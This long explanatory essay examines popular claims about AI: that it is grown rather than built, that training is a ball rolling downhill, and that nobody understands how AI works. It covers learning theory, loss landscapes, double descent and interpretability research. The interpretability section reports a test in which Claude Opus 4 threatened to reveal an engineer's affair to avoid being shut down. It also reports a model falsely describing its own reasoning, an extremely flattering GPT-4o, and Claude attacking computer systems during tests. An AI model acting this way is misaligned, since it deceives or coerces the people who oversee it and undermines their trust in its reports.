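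Selective breeding is a closer comparison than wild evolution, in which nobody decides what to select for. A breeder decides what to breed for, as a developer decides what to reward, and neither writes the genes or the parameters. The interpretability company Goodfire uses this comparison for ordinary training.

### Can anyone predict the result?

Someone who hears that AI is grown or found may conclude that its makers have no idea what will come out. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that training is regular enough for a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics. Researchers can record every parameter, activation and gradient at every step, so in their view the obstacle is complexity and not secrecy. They give five lines of evidence:

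1. Researchers can solve the equations of training exactly for some simplified networks.
2. The mathematics also becomes simpler for infinitely large networks, much as the gas laws come from treating a gas as infinitely many molecules.
3. Simple formulas describe some overall quantities, such as the loss, even in large models.
4. Researchers can work out the effects of some training settings separately. With the right scaling, for example, engineers can tune the step size on a small model and reuse it on a much wider one.
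5. Networks with different architectures and training data often behave alike.

The formulas in the third line include scaling laws, which developers already rely on. Within one family of models, the loss falls as a power of the computation used in training. If the exponent were −0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would multiply the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A developer can therefore train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and forecast the loss of a large model before training it. But nobody can reliably calculate the exponent from the data and the architecture, so developers have to measure it. A forecast of the loss also doesn't specify which skills the model will have.

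Simon and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still train networks with methods "discovered largely through trial and error" and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They also describe the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science". This admission is more convincing than the forecast in their title because they are theorists making the case for their own field.

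### A network simple enough to solve

The best-known solvable case is the deep linear network, which has several layers but not the usual curved functions between them. It can therefore compute only what a single layer could, but its learning is still complicated because the parameters of different layers multiply one another. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how such a network learns.

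Their later paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), has an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a slightly fuller version of the example, all four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying or having petals. The network receives an item's name and has to output its properties.

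A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits this information into separate patterns and gives each one a strength, s. A pattern that many items and properties share has a larger s. In a network with two layers of parameters, let a be the strength of a pattern in the first layer and b its strength in the second. The network has learned the pattern when ab = s. With time measured in suitable units, gradient descent changes the two strengths at these rates:

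- rate of change of a = b(s − ab)
- rate of change of b = a(s − ab)

Each layer's rate depends on the strength of the other. When both are near zero, almost nothing happens. As one grows, it speeds up the other, and learning accelerates until ab gets close to s. If a and b start equal, with a small product u, the network has half-learned the pattern at time ln(s/u − 1)/(2s). The s in the denominator means that strong patterns come first. With u = 0.001, the results are:

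| Pattern | Strength s | Half-learned at time | Learned by time 2 | Learned by time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 2.65 | 1.49 | 94% | over 99% |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 2.15 | 37% | 95% |
| Canary or salmon, oak or rose | 1.00 | 3.45 | 5% | 29% |

With a step size of 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 training steps. At step 3,000, the network separates animals from plants almost perfectly but still largely confuses the canary with the salmon. Nobody programmed that order, but anyone with the list of properties can calculate it before training starts. The order also depends on the network's depth, since a network with a single layer of parameters would have learned 63% of every pattern after one unit of time, whatever the pattern's strength.

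The solution assumes small starting values and inputs that don't overlap. Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with curved functions on 32 items with 1,000 properties each. Its learning curves were similar, but the researchers warned that the match probably depends on the problem. Simon and colleagues cite several later studies in which ordinary networks often learned simpler patterns before complex ones. No one can yet do this calculation for a language model.

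### Similar networks from different starting points

If two deep linear networks are trained on the same data from different small random numbers, they finish with different parameters but give the same outputs. Their internal numbers for the four items also have nearly the same geometry, apart from a rotation like the one applied earlier to "dog", "cat" and "loan", because that geometry depends on the data.

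Larger networks show a looser version of this. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Olah says that every vision model contains curve detectors, parts of the network that respond to curved edges. Researchers found another kind of detector first in artificial networks and later in rodents. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They also report that as language models get better, their internal representations become more like those of vision models.

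It is unclear how far this convergence extends. Olah calls the wider idea that many systems settle on the same natural concepts "wild speculation" from a few data points. Every network his team checked had a neuron for Donald Trump, but only some had one for Barack Obama. Simon and colleagues note that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how similarity is measured, and that researchers haven't agreed on a measure. They also list how wide a range of models converges as an open question.

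The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that training could produce just anything. Even so, curve detectors formed because they are useful for recognising images, not because an engineer designed them, and researchers discovered them afterwards.

### Why the phrase is still worth defending

A bridge designer can specify a beam and say what it is for, but the developers of a language model can't write down the mechanism they want for a task such as long division and have training install it. After training, they can't look up which mechanism they got. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that, despite neural networks' skill, "by default, we have no idea how they work". He had to take apart a deliberately tiny network to find out what it had learned.

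Better theory might not explain how a model produces a particular answer. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to describe broad statistics of training, and they expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. An engineer could one day predict a model's loss to three decimal places and still not know how the model classifies a contract as unfair.

Developers also can't easily choose what a model learns from an example. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes training a model on mathematics written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at mathematics and also learns to talk like a pirate. Someone reading the text would spot that side effect, but many others are harder to see. The same update also strengthened features for encouraging language and for sentences that begin with "So".

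Goodfire is trying to give developers that choice, under the name "intentional design". Its method breaks down the update from each training example into the features it would strengthen or weaken. Labels on the features show what the model is about to learn, and an algorithm keeps some changes and blocks others. Deleting the part of the gradient that represents pirate speech fails because the model learns another way to represent it, but Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this. In separate work on reducing false statements, the company used a detector on a frozen copy of the model to score answers during reinforcement learning. It reports that the detector kept working over billions of tokens of training.

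In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Goodfire's Eric Ho says that customers could "intentionally design" a model instead of growing it from data. Goodfire hopes to sell this product, and its pitch is more persuasive if ordinary training looks blind. The company calls training a "lottery ticket", though it concedes that scaling laws predict results at the largest scale. It also says that its current techniques shape fairly simple behaviours and rewire only small circuits. It expects most of the early benefits in post-training, after pretraining has formed most of the model's internal structure. Even if the method works as hoped, developers would be reshaping mechanisms that they did not design.

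### A replacement of about the same length

The wording that Amodei quotes, "grown more than they are built", is better than the blunter versions because it allows that people build some of an AI system. But it doesn't explain which parts are built and which are grown. "People design AI's training, not its inner workings" does. It also keeps the true part of the phrase without suggesting that AI is alive, that it was found by luck, or that nobody made the decisions that shaped it.

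## The claim that training is a ball rolling downhill

Teachers usually explain gradient descent with a landscape. Each point is one setting of all the parameters, and its height is the loss. The 2017 chapter on gradient descent in 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a series of mathematics videos, compares the process to a ball rolling down a hill into one of many possible valleys. In *Gradient descent*, a lesson from the online school DeepLearning.AI, the student imagines standing on a grassy slope and looking for an efficient way down. In *Maths in a minute* (2021), an explainer from *Plus*, a mathematics magazine at the University of Cambridge, a walker lost in mist feels for the downhill direction and hopes to reach a village at the bottom.

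These pictures correctly show the central point, that each step uses only the slope at the model's current position. In the one-parameter model from earlier, the loss is 9(w − 3)², a single valley with its lowest point at w = 3. The gradient at w = 2 showed that w should rise but not where the bottom was. The walker is a better picture than the ball because a ball has momentum, while plain gradient descent keeps no speed from one step to the next.

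A listener will probably also conclude that training glides downhill, can get trapped in a poor valley, and comes to rest at the bottom. These conclusions are mostly wrong for large networks.

### Saddle points

A local minimum is a point where every small move raises the loss, even if the loss is lower somewhere else. Experts used to worry about them too. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio wrote in 2007 that training runs from random starting values "appear to often get trapped in poor local minima or plateaus", as quoted on a Simon Fraser University course page.

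The two-layer linear network from the previous section shows another way training can stall. For a pattern of strength 1, with strength a in the first layer and b in the second, the loss is (1 − ab)²/2.

| a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.510 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.158 |

At a = b = 0 the slope is zero, so gradient descent would never leave that exact point. Raising both numbers lowers the loss, so the point isn't a minimum. Raising one and lowering the other increases the loss. Mathematicians call this a saddle point, because a saddle curves up towards the horse's head and tail and down towards its sides. The ground nearby is almost flat, which is why the network learned slowly at first and then sped up.

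*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) argued that large networks have far more saddle points than poor local minima. Suppose that at a flat point the surface is equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, independently. With two parameters, one flat point in four is a minimum. With 20 parameters, about one in a million is, and with billions the chance is effectively zero. Real curvatures aren't independent, so the paper relies on a more careful result from statistical physics about random surfaces. On those surfaces, flat points with a high loss nearly always have downward directions, and most minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. The researchers found the same pattern in a small network trained on shrunken images.

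Plus describes this work as a mathematical proof about neural networks and says there is "a really good chance" of reaching the lowest point of all. But the mathematics was about random surfaces, and the evidence about networks came from a small experiment. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) calls the extension to large networks an "appealing conjecture". *The problem of local optima (part 1)*, a lesson from the Swedish university KTH, more accurately says that bad minima rarely trap training and that this is "mostly an empirical observation". Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) does prove a narrower result, that in deep linear networks with squared loss, every local minimum is as low as the lowest point. Practical networks aren't linear, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

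Recent measurements also suggest that language models don't train inside a simple bowl. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 saved versions of models with up to 787 million parameters, taken from more than 100 training runs. They consistently found directions where the loss surface curved downward, though much less strongly than it curved upward in others. Developers normally stop pretraining when they have used the planned amount of text, whether or not the model has reached a minimum.

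### Solutions connected by low ground

The two-layer model has a loss of zero whenever the product of a and b is 1, so its lowest points form a continuous curve rather than a single point. The parameters could move along this curve from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2) without any rise in the loss, but a straight line between them would pass through (1.25, 1.25), where the loss is higher.

Two negative numbers also work, but a ridge separates these solutions from the positive ones. Extra parameters remove the ridge. Suppose each layer has a pair of numbers, and the network multiplies matching numbers and adds the products. Setting both layers to (1, 0) is a solution, and so is setting both to (−1, 0). Rotating the two pairs together turns one solution into the other while keeping the output at 1.

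In 2018, two research groups found similar connections between real image classifiers. They trained networks separately from different random starting parameters, then searched for paths between the finished parameters. The loss rose steeply along the straight line between two networks but stayed low along curved paths. Training doesn't normally follow these paths, but the results suggest that the good solutions for a large network are often parts of one connected region, rather than the separate pits shown in the usual drawing.

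### Steps too long for the valley

A ball released on a hillside can't roll higher than its starting point, but gradient descent can raise the loss above its starting value. Suppose the loss is (a/2)w², where a is the curvature. The slope is aw, so with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies w by 1 − 0.1a. If a is greater than 20, each step from a nonzero w increases the loss.

| Curvature a | Multiplier | w over three steps | Result |
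|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Glides to the bottom |
| 15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | Crosses the valley at every step but settles |
| 20 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | Bounces for ever |
| 25 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | Climbs the walls |

The threshold is a = 20, which is 2 divided by the step size. The one-parameter model at the start has a curvature of 18, so its largest safe step size is about 0.11, which is why its loss rose with a step size of 0.2.

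The curvature of a network's loss differs from one direction to another, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. According to standard theory, training works only if the sharpness stays below 2 divided by the step size. In a bowl, the steps diverge if the curvature in even one direction is above that threshold.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, usually doesn't stay below the stability threshold of 2 divided by the step size. They trained mostly small image classifiers, using all the training examples at every step so that random batches would not obscure the result. In one run the step size was 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, and the parameters began to swing back and forth across the valley.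 The swings grew, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped.

In a true bowl, the loss would then have grown without limit. Instead, the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over time, with many small rises. The researchers saw the same behaviour in many kinds of network and named it the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during another run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and levelled off near the new threshold of 300.

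Training can avoid the edge, but it then takes far longer. One standard image network finished training in 329 steps with a step size of 0.16. The researchers calculated that a step size small enough to keep it below the threshold throughout would have required at least 16,622 steps, about 50 times as many.

### Why the loss still falls

The swings reduce the sharpness. Suppose the curvature a is also a parameter, and the valley floor drops as a rises, so that the loss is (a/2)w² − a. With a step size of 0.1, each step changes a by 0.1 − 0.05w². While w is small, a rises, as the sharpness does in real networks. When w is 2, a falls by 0.1 per step. On average, a stays level when w² averages 2.

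Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used the general form of this effect to calculate the average path of training, which they call the central flow. This path is a smooth curve through the middle of the zigzag, and the loss falls steadily along it even while the measured loss jumps up and down. The calculated paths closely matched those of several practical networks. The ball picture is therefore partly right, since the average path runs smoothly downhill, although it turns away from regions where the loss surface curves too sharply.

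The theory's derivation was informal, it covered only training on the full set of examples, and it didn't explain why sharpness rises. Several later papers improve on it. *Rod Flow* (2026) follows gradient descent more closely than the central flow does on a simple test surface. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds a separate equation for the size of the swings, which lets it reproduce the overshoot when the sharpness first reaches the threshold. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) replaces the informal argument with a derivation of the central flow as a mathematical limit of gradient descent.

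Language models are harder to study because they train on random batches, usually with Adam. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest step that would make the loss rise as a proxy for sharpness, which takes less compute than measuring sharpness directly. By this measure, sharpness kept increasing during the training of Olmo 2 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

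Researchers disagree about how often language models train at the edge. Cai and colleagues found that it was common, but that training left the edge when batches were small or the step size had dropped far enough. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* that most training occurs at an edge whatever the batch size. They varied both the batch size and the step size, and found that with small batches the instability comes mainly from the randomness of the batches. Cai and colleagues varied only the step size around each saved version of the model, so some of the disagreement is about what counts as an edge.

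Meterez and colleagues also tested how well a simple bowl approximates the real loss landscape. They fitted one to the loss at various points in the training of a 150-million-parameter model, then continued training on the bowl instead. The predictions of bowls fitted early in training failed almost immediately. A bowl fitted 90% of the way through predicted the remaining fall in the loss to within 10% for most or all of the rest of the run. The valley in the textbook drawing is therefore a reasonable local approximation late in training, but a poor description of the whole run.

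### The rule that big models must overfit

Along with the landscape, courses often teach that a model with too many parameters will overfit. An overfitted model fits chance details in its training examples and does badly on new ones. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* illustrates this with dots on a chart. A wiggly line can pass through every dot, including those a straight line misses, and still be useless for predicting the next one. By this rule, errors on new examples should first fall and then rise as a model grows.

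In 2018, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that as some models grow, their errors fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. One experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The error on new images peaked when the model had about 10,000 adjustable numbers for each digit, just enough to fit every training image, and larger models did better. A year later, a paper co-written by Boaz Barak of Harvard reported the pattern in modern neural networks, both as networks grew and as a network of fixed size trained for longer. The pattern was clearest when the researchers had deliberately mislabelled some of the images.

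A linear model with p parameters, fit to 100 noisy examples, shows where the peak comes from. The inputs are independent numbers drawn from a bell curve. If many settings fit all the examples, the model uses the one with the smallest parameters, which is the one gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. Noise in the examples then increases the average error on new ones by p/(99 − p) times the noise variance when p is below 99, and by 100/(p − 101) times the noise variance when p is above 101.

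| Parameters | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With about 100 parameters, the model can only just fit the examples, and matching their noise requires extreme parameter values. With 1,000 parameters, many settings fit, and the one with the smallest values spreads the noise across so many parameters that it hardly affects new predictions. The formula leaves out errors from failing to learn the true pattern, so it doesn't show that a bigger model is always better.

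Belkin's explanation is similar. Larger models can represent more curves, so training is more likely to find a smooth one that fits. The statistician Alicia Curth and colleagues object that the second descent is an artefact of using the number of parameters to measure complexity. When they reanalysed the simpler statistical models from the early experiments with a different measure, the traditional curve returned. Their objection is about how to describe the results, and it also counts against the popular rule. On either account, nobody can tell from the number of parameters alone whether a model will overfit.

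The rule is an even worse guide to the pretraining of language models, which often train on far more tokens than they have parameters. The smaller Olmo 3 model trained on about 850 tokens for each of its parameters, so it was far from fitting every token exactly. Overfitting is still a risk when developers train repeatedly on a small dataset, as they may in post-training.

### Who needs a better picture?

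The ball analogy does little harm to a lay listener. Someone who learns from it that training lowers errors step by step, without a map, won't have to unlearn anything important when they hear about saddle points. The one conclusion to guard against is that training finds the best possible model, an idea Plus encourages by describing gradient descent as a way to find the "optimal configuration" of a network.

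Students who believe that training works like a ball rolling downhill can lose time and money. A student who expects the loss to fall at every step may shrink the step size whenever it rises, and then wait many times longer than necessary. Another may blame a local minimum for a failure caused by bad data or a bug.

Corrections can also introduce new mistakes. Sharda's *think about local minima in thousands of dimensions* describes how a Welch Labs video replaced the picture of a trapped ball with the idea that training would have to get stuck in every dimension at once. The post then gives the 1,536 numbers in a GPT-3.5 vector as an example of those dimensions. But those numbers are activations, and the landscape has one dimension for each parameter, which means billions for a large model.

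Policymakers can ignore the difference between gliding and zigzagging, because no sensible rule about AI depends on it. The claim about overfitting matters more to them, because an official who believes that larger models must get worse might expect progress to stop on its own and put off preparing for more capable systems. The rolling ball is probably one of the least harmful of the seven sentences, since people rarely use it to argue that AI is safe, dangerous or overrated.

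"Training reduces errors in small, uneven steps" is only one word longer than the original. A teacher who wants to keep the landscape metaphor could say, "Training is a walk downhill in thick fog, with strides that often overshoot."

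## The claim that nobody understands how AI works

Some of the people who build AI say that nobody understands how it works. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, had admitted much the same in 2024. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Gao in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page of their book's online supplement, and answer the title question "No."

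The makers of Olmo 3 know every arithmetic operation in their models and have published how they trained them. Whether they understand their AI depends on what else there is to understand.

### Four kinds of understanding

| What someone might understand | State of knowledge in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The arithmetic that turns input into output | Complete: anyone with the parameters and the code can repeat every step |
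| The training procedure | Developers know their own; outsiders know the details only for open models such as Olmo 3 |
| The computation that training has produced | Partial: full accounts of a few tiny networks, fragments for large models |
| What the model will do in a new situation, and how to correct it | Limited: developers rely mostly on testing and further training |

The arithmetic alone explains very little. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a car's differential, the set of gears that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how a differential works wants to hear about gears, and an answer about quantum fields would be true but useless. Their example of full understanding is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could say what each of its numbers meant and predict what changing it would do, which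 nobody can do for a language model.

Calling a model a "black box" confuses being unable to see inside it with being unable to understand it. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) describes a talk at a university event where the speaker presented AIs as black boxes that no one fully understands. Henry, who calls himself an armchair researcher, agrees that no one fully understands them but disagrees that they are black boxes. A person who uses a model over the internet sees only text go in and come out, but anyone who has the parameters can read the activations at every layer. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s, and they still argue about what it does. Henry offers the worm as reassurance that incomplete understanding is normal in science, but it is also a warning that full access may not lead to full understanding, even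 after forty years.

### What Andreessen Horowitz told governments

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, made the opposite mistake. In 2023 it told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that advocates of AI safety rules often bring up the black box problem but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm was arguing for open-source AI, and it said these advancements, which it didn't name, ensured the integrity of open models. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, sent to a House of Lords inquiry, also praises open source for giving academics "an unbounded laboratory", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the central puzzle was already solved.

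Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that no reasonable misreading could excuse it. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, later conceded under questioning that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, one of more than a dozen people who signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread it and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Yudkowsky and Soares, who collected these replies, know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. They are committed opponents of the firm's position, but the admissions by Casado and Carmack come from the firm's own side.

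### Is the black box a myth?

The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio thinks the AI industry profits from seeming not to understand its products. *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) starts with a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 play an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was having an affair. In 84% of its responses, it threatened to expose him. The news site Axios covered the result and reminded readers that the inner workings of such models are a black box.

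Salvaggio thinks the prompt explains the result, because it left the model only two options, blackmail or shutdown, and the model continued the story. In another test, Anthropic told Claude to act boldly in service of its values, and Claude reported an imaginary fraud at a drug company. Salvaggio argues that neither response involved moral reasoning, because a model responds to text by generating similar text, and "we know how that part works". Nobody can trace how training turned a mass of data into particular correlations. But in Salvaggio's view, talk of a deeper mystery makes the product seem more intelligent and shifts public worry from people AI already affects to hypothetical systems. It also distracts from what companies could disclose now, such as their training data, their system prompts and the standards they use to judge outputs.

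The argument about disclosure is right. A company can't use the difficulty of interpretability as an excuse for keeping its system prompts and training data secret. Salvaggio points out that much of the personality of xAI's chatbot Grok came from a line in its system prompt asking for "truthful and based insights". Publishing that line doesn't require understanding any of the model's neurons, and Olmo 3 shows that a developer can publish its training data too.

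Salvaggio's explanation of the model's behaviour is much weaker. "It continued the story" would fit a polite acceptance of shutdown as well as it fits the blackmail and the fraud report. It doesn't explain why the figure was 84% and not 20%, or what change to the emails would lower it. His denial that the model made any moral inference is a claim about its internal computation, which he elsewhere agrees is opaque. He also accepts that Amodei's admission was accurate in context. Andreessen Horowitz had money at stake when it said that AI models were no longer black boxes, so a commercial interest can lie behind the claim that AI is understood as well as the claim that it isn't.

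### Clock arithmetic

The literal claim that nobody understands how any AI works is false, because researchers have recovered the complete algorithm of a few very small networks. In the best-known example, a tiny network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. This is called modular addition, and adding hours on a clock works the same way. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 paper by Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues, explains how the network does it.

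On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. Adding 9 and 5 means turning the hand 270 degrees from 12 o'clock and then another 150. The total is 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60, so the hand ends at 2 o'clock. This gives the remainder of 14 divided by 12 without any division.

The network does this with cosines and sines. Those of 270 degrees are 0 and −1, and those of 150 degrees are about −0.87 and 0.5. A rule from school trigonometry combines them:

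- Cosine of the sum: 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- Sine of the sum: (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. On the 12-hour clock, 2 scores 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 are close behind at 0.87. Adding another hand that turns five times as fast widens the gap. The answer 2 then scores a total of 2, and the next-best answers, 12 and 4, score only 1. With 113 positions on the dial, the neighbours are even closer together, and the network that Nanda's team studied used five hands at different speeds.

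The researchers tested this account by editing the network. It could no longer add when they removed the five frequencies, but it still could when they removed everything else.

Nanda's team also explained a sudden improvement during training. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised those early on but failed on the rest for thousands of passes through the data. Then, around the ten-thousandth pass, it quickly became almost perfect on sums it had never seen. OpenAI researchers had reported such delayed jumps in 2022 and named them grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda's team found that the clock mechanism had been growing gradually since shortly after the network memorised its training sums. Training also penalised large parameters, which favoured a compact rule over a stored list, and the score on new sums jumped when the memorised answers faded.

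Even this success doesn't transfer automatically to other networks. *The Clock and the Pizza*, another 2023 paper, found that networks with a slightly different design learned a different method for the same sums. The clock network also performs only one task, with a correct answer that anyone can check, whereas a language model performs too many tasks to list.

### Features in superposition

Large models have proved harder to analyze, partly because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A neuron here is one of the numbers computed in the middle of a feed-forward layer. The best-known example, in an image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

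The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has numbers by giving them overlapping directions. Three features can share two numbers if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only feature A is active, the two numbers are (1, 0). Reading along A's direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can set to zero. The network can therefore recover any of the three features as long as only one is active. If A and B are both active, each reads as 0.5, and the network loses some information about their strength. Thousands of numbers allow many more directions that hardly interfere, so the method works well when most features are inactive most of the time.

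A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo the packing. It turns a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which must be zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. If this works, each entry stands for one recognisable feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that make it active, and switch it on or off to see what changes. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* explains that circuits combine features into algorithms.

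The rebuilt activations turned out to be poor copies. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model would usually make its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Papers had reported the rise in loss on a plain scale, which made the damage look small. If loss falls with computation to the power −0.05, as in the earlier example, lowering it from 5.0 to 4.5 takes about 8 times the computation, but lowering it from 2.0 to 1.5 takes about 315 times. Bushnaq's figures are extrapolations, and autoencoders have improved since, but a set of features that looked good could clearly leave out a lot of the information the model used.

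### Tracing one answer at a time

Anthropic built a more ambitious method on similar features and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the company's 2025 account of the results, begins by conceding that "for the most part, the mechanisms by which they do so are unknown", referring to how language models do what they do. The method, circuit tracing, works like this:

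1. Train a replacement for the feed-forward parts, made of features that are mostly inactive and that imitate the original's outputs.
2. Run one prompt, and add correction terms so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the real model.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. The effect of each feature on the next is then simple enough to calculate.
4. Discard the weak connections, and group and label the features that remain.
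5. Suppress or insert those features in the real model, and check that its answer changes as the diagram predicts.

In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model output "Sacramento". A direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed, so the model used both an association and a two-step inference. Salvaggio's description of associated words covers the direct link but not the step through Texas.

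To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. If the rough path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. That explanation was false, which matters because people often propose to solve the black-box problem by asking the AI. Another experiment found that Claude chose rhymes before writing the lines that led to them.

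These cases were successes. The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction may overstate how well the method explains Claude as a whole, because the prompts were short and the researchers had chosen them. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of work. The diagrams don't show why attention went where it did, because the method holds attention fixed. The correction terms stand for computation that the features don't capture. Even so, the experiments with Texas and California established how a commercial model reached a particular answer.

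### Two teams lower their sights

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped treating complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. That March it had reported that sparse autoencoders did worse at spotting harmful requests than a probe, a much simpler tool that computes a weighted sum of activations, like the one described earlier for finding animal words. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December, Nanda and seven colleagues announced a turn to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. They recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for a safety goal, trying the simplest methods first, and inventing new ones only after these have failed.

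*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's research on whether Claude can tell that it is being tested, in which adding a chosen direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex techniques. Nanda had already told Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, and that he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

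*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply from a critic, argues that this policy will select the wrong research. It says that studying a model's insides takes a lot of resources, so such work will often lose out to simpler tests of behaviour. The surviving work will be whatever scored well on the chosen task, even if it taught nobody anything about the model. The objection is persuasive over a span of decades, but less so for a team that has to judge a model before its release next month.

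Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. It used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks but now favours work that could help safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. The company also needs to find out why Claude attacked real computer systems during tests, and the team has helped investigate those incidents. The two best-known industrial teams thus no longer prioritise complete understanding. This is strong evidence that neither is close to achieving it, but weaker evidence that nobody ever will, since Anthropic's reasons have as much to do with urgency as with difficulty.

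Researchers have repaired some errors in AI models. In late 2024, Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, demonstrated a fix for a known chatbot mistake, saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. It looked for the numbers inside a small Llama model that were most active when the model made the mistake, and found some linked to dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. In dates and Bible verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. Suppressing these numbers produced the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but said the same bug in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to fix.

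Larger faults have usually needed other methods. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no one found a circuit responsible for it. Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, wrote that the field still lacked a real success in AI safety. The forensic work that Lindsey describes may become one.

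### The strongest results of 2026

Researchers have nevertheless learned more about large models in the past year, often with simpler tools. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through a model's ordinary neurons instead of the features of an autoencoder, a second network that has to be trained and introduces reconstruction errors. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. On the city, state and capital question, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the answer by adjusting those neurons.

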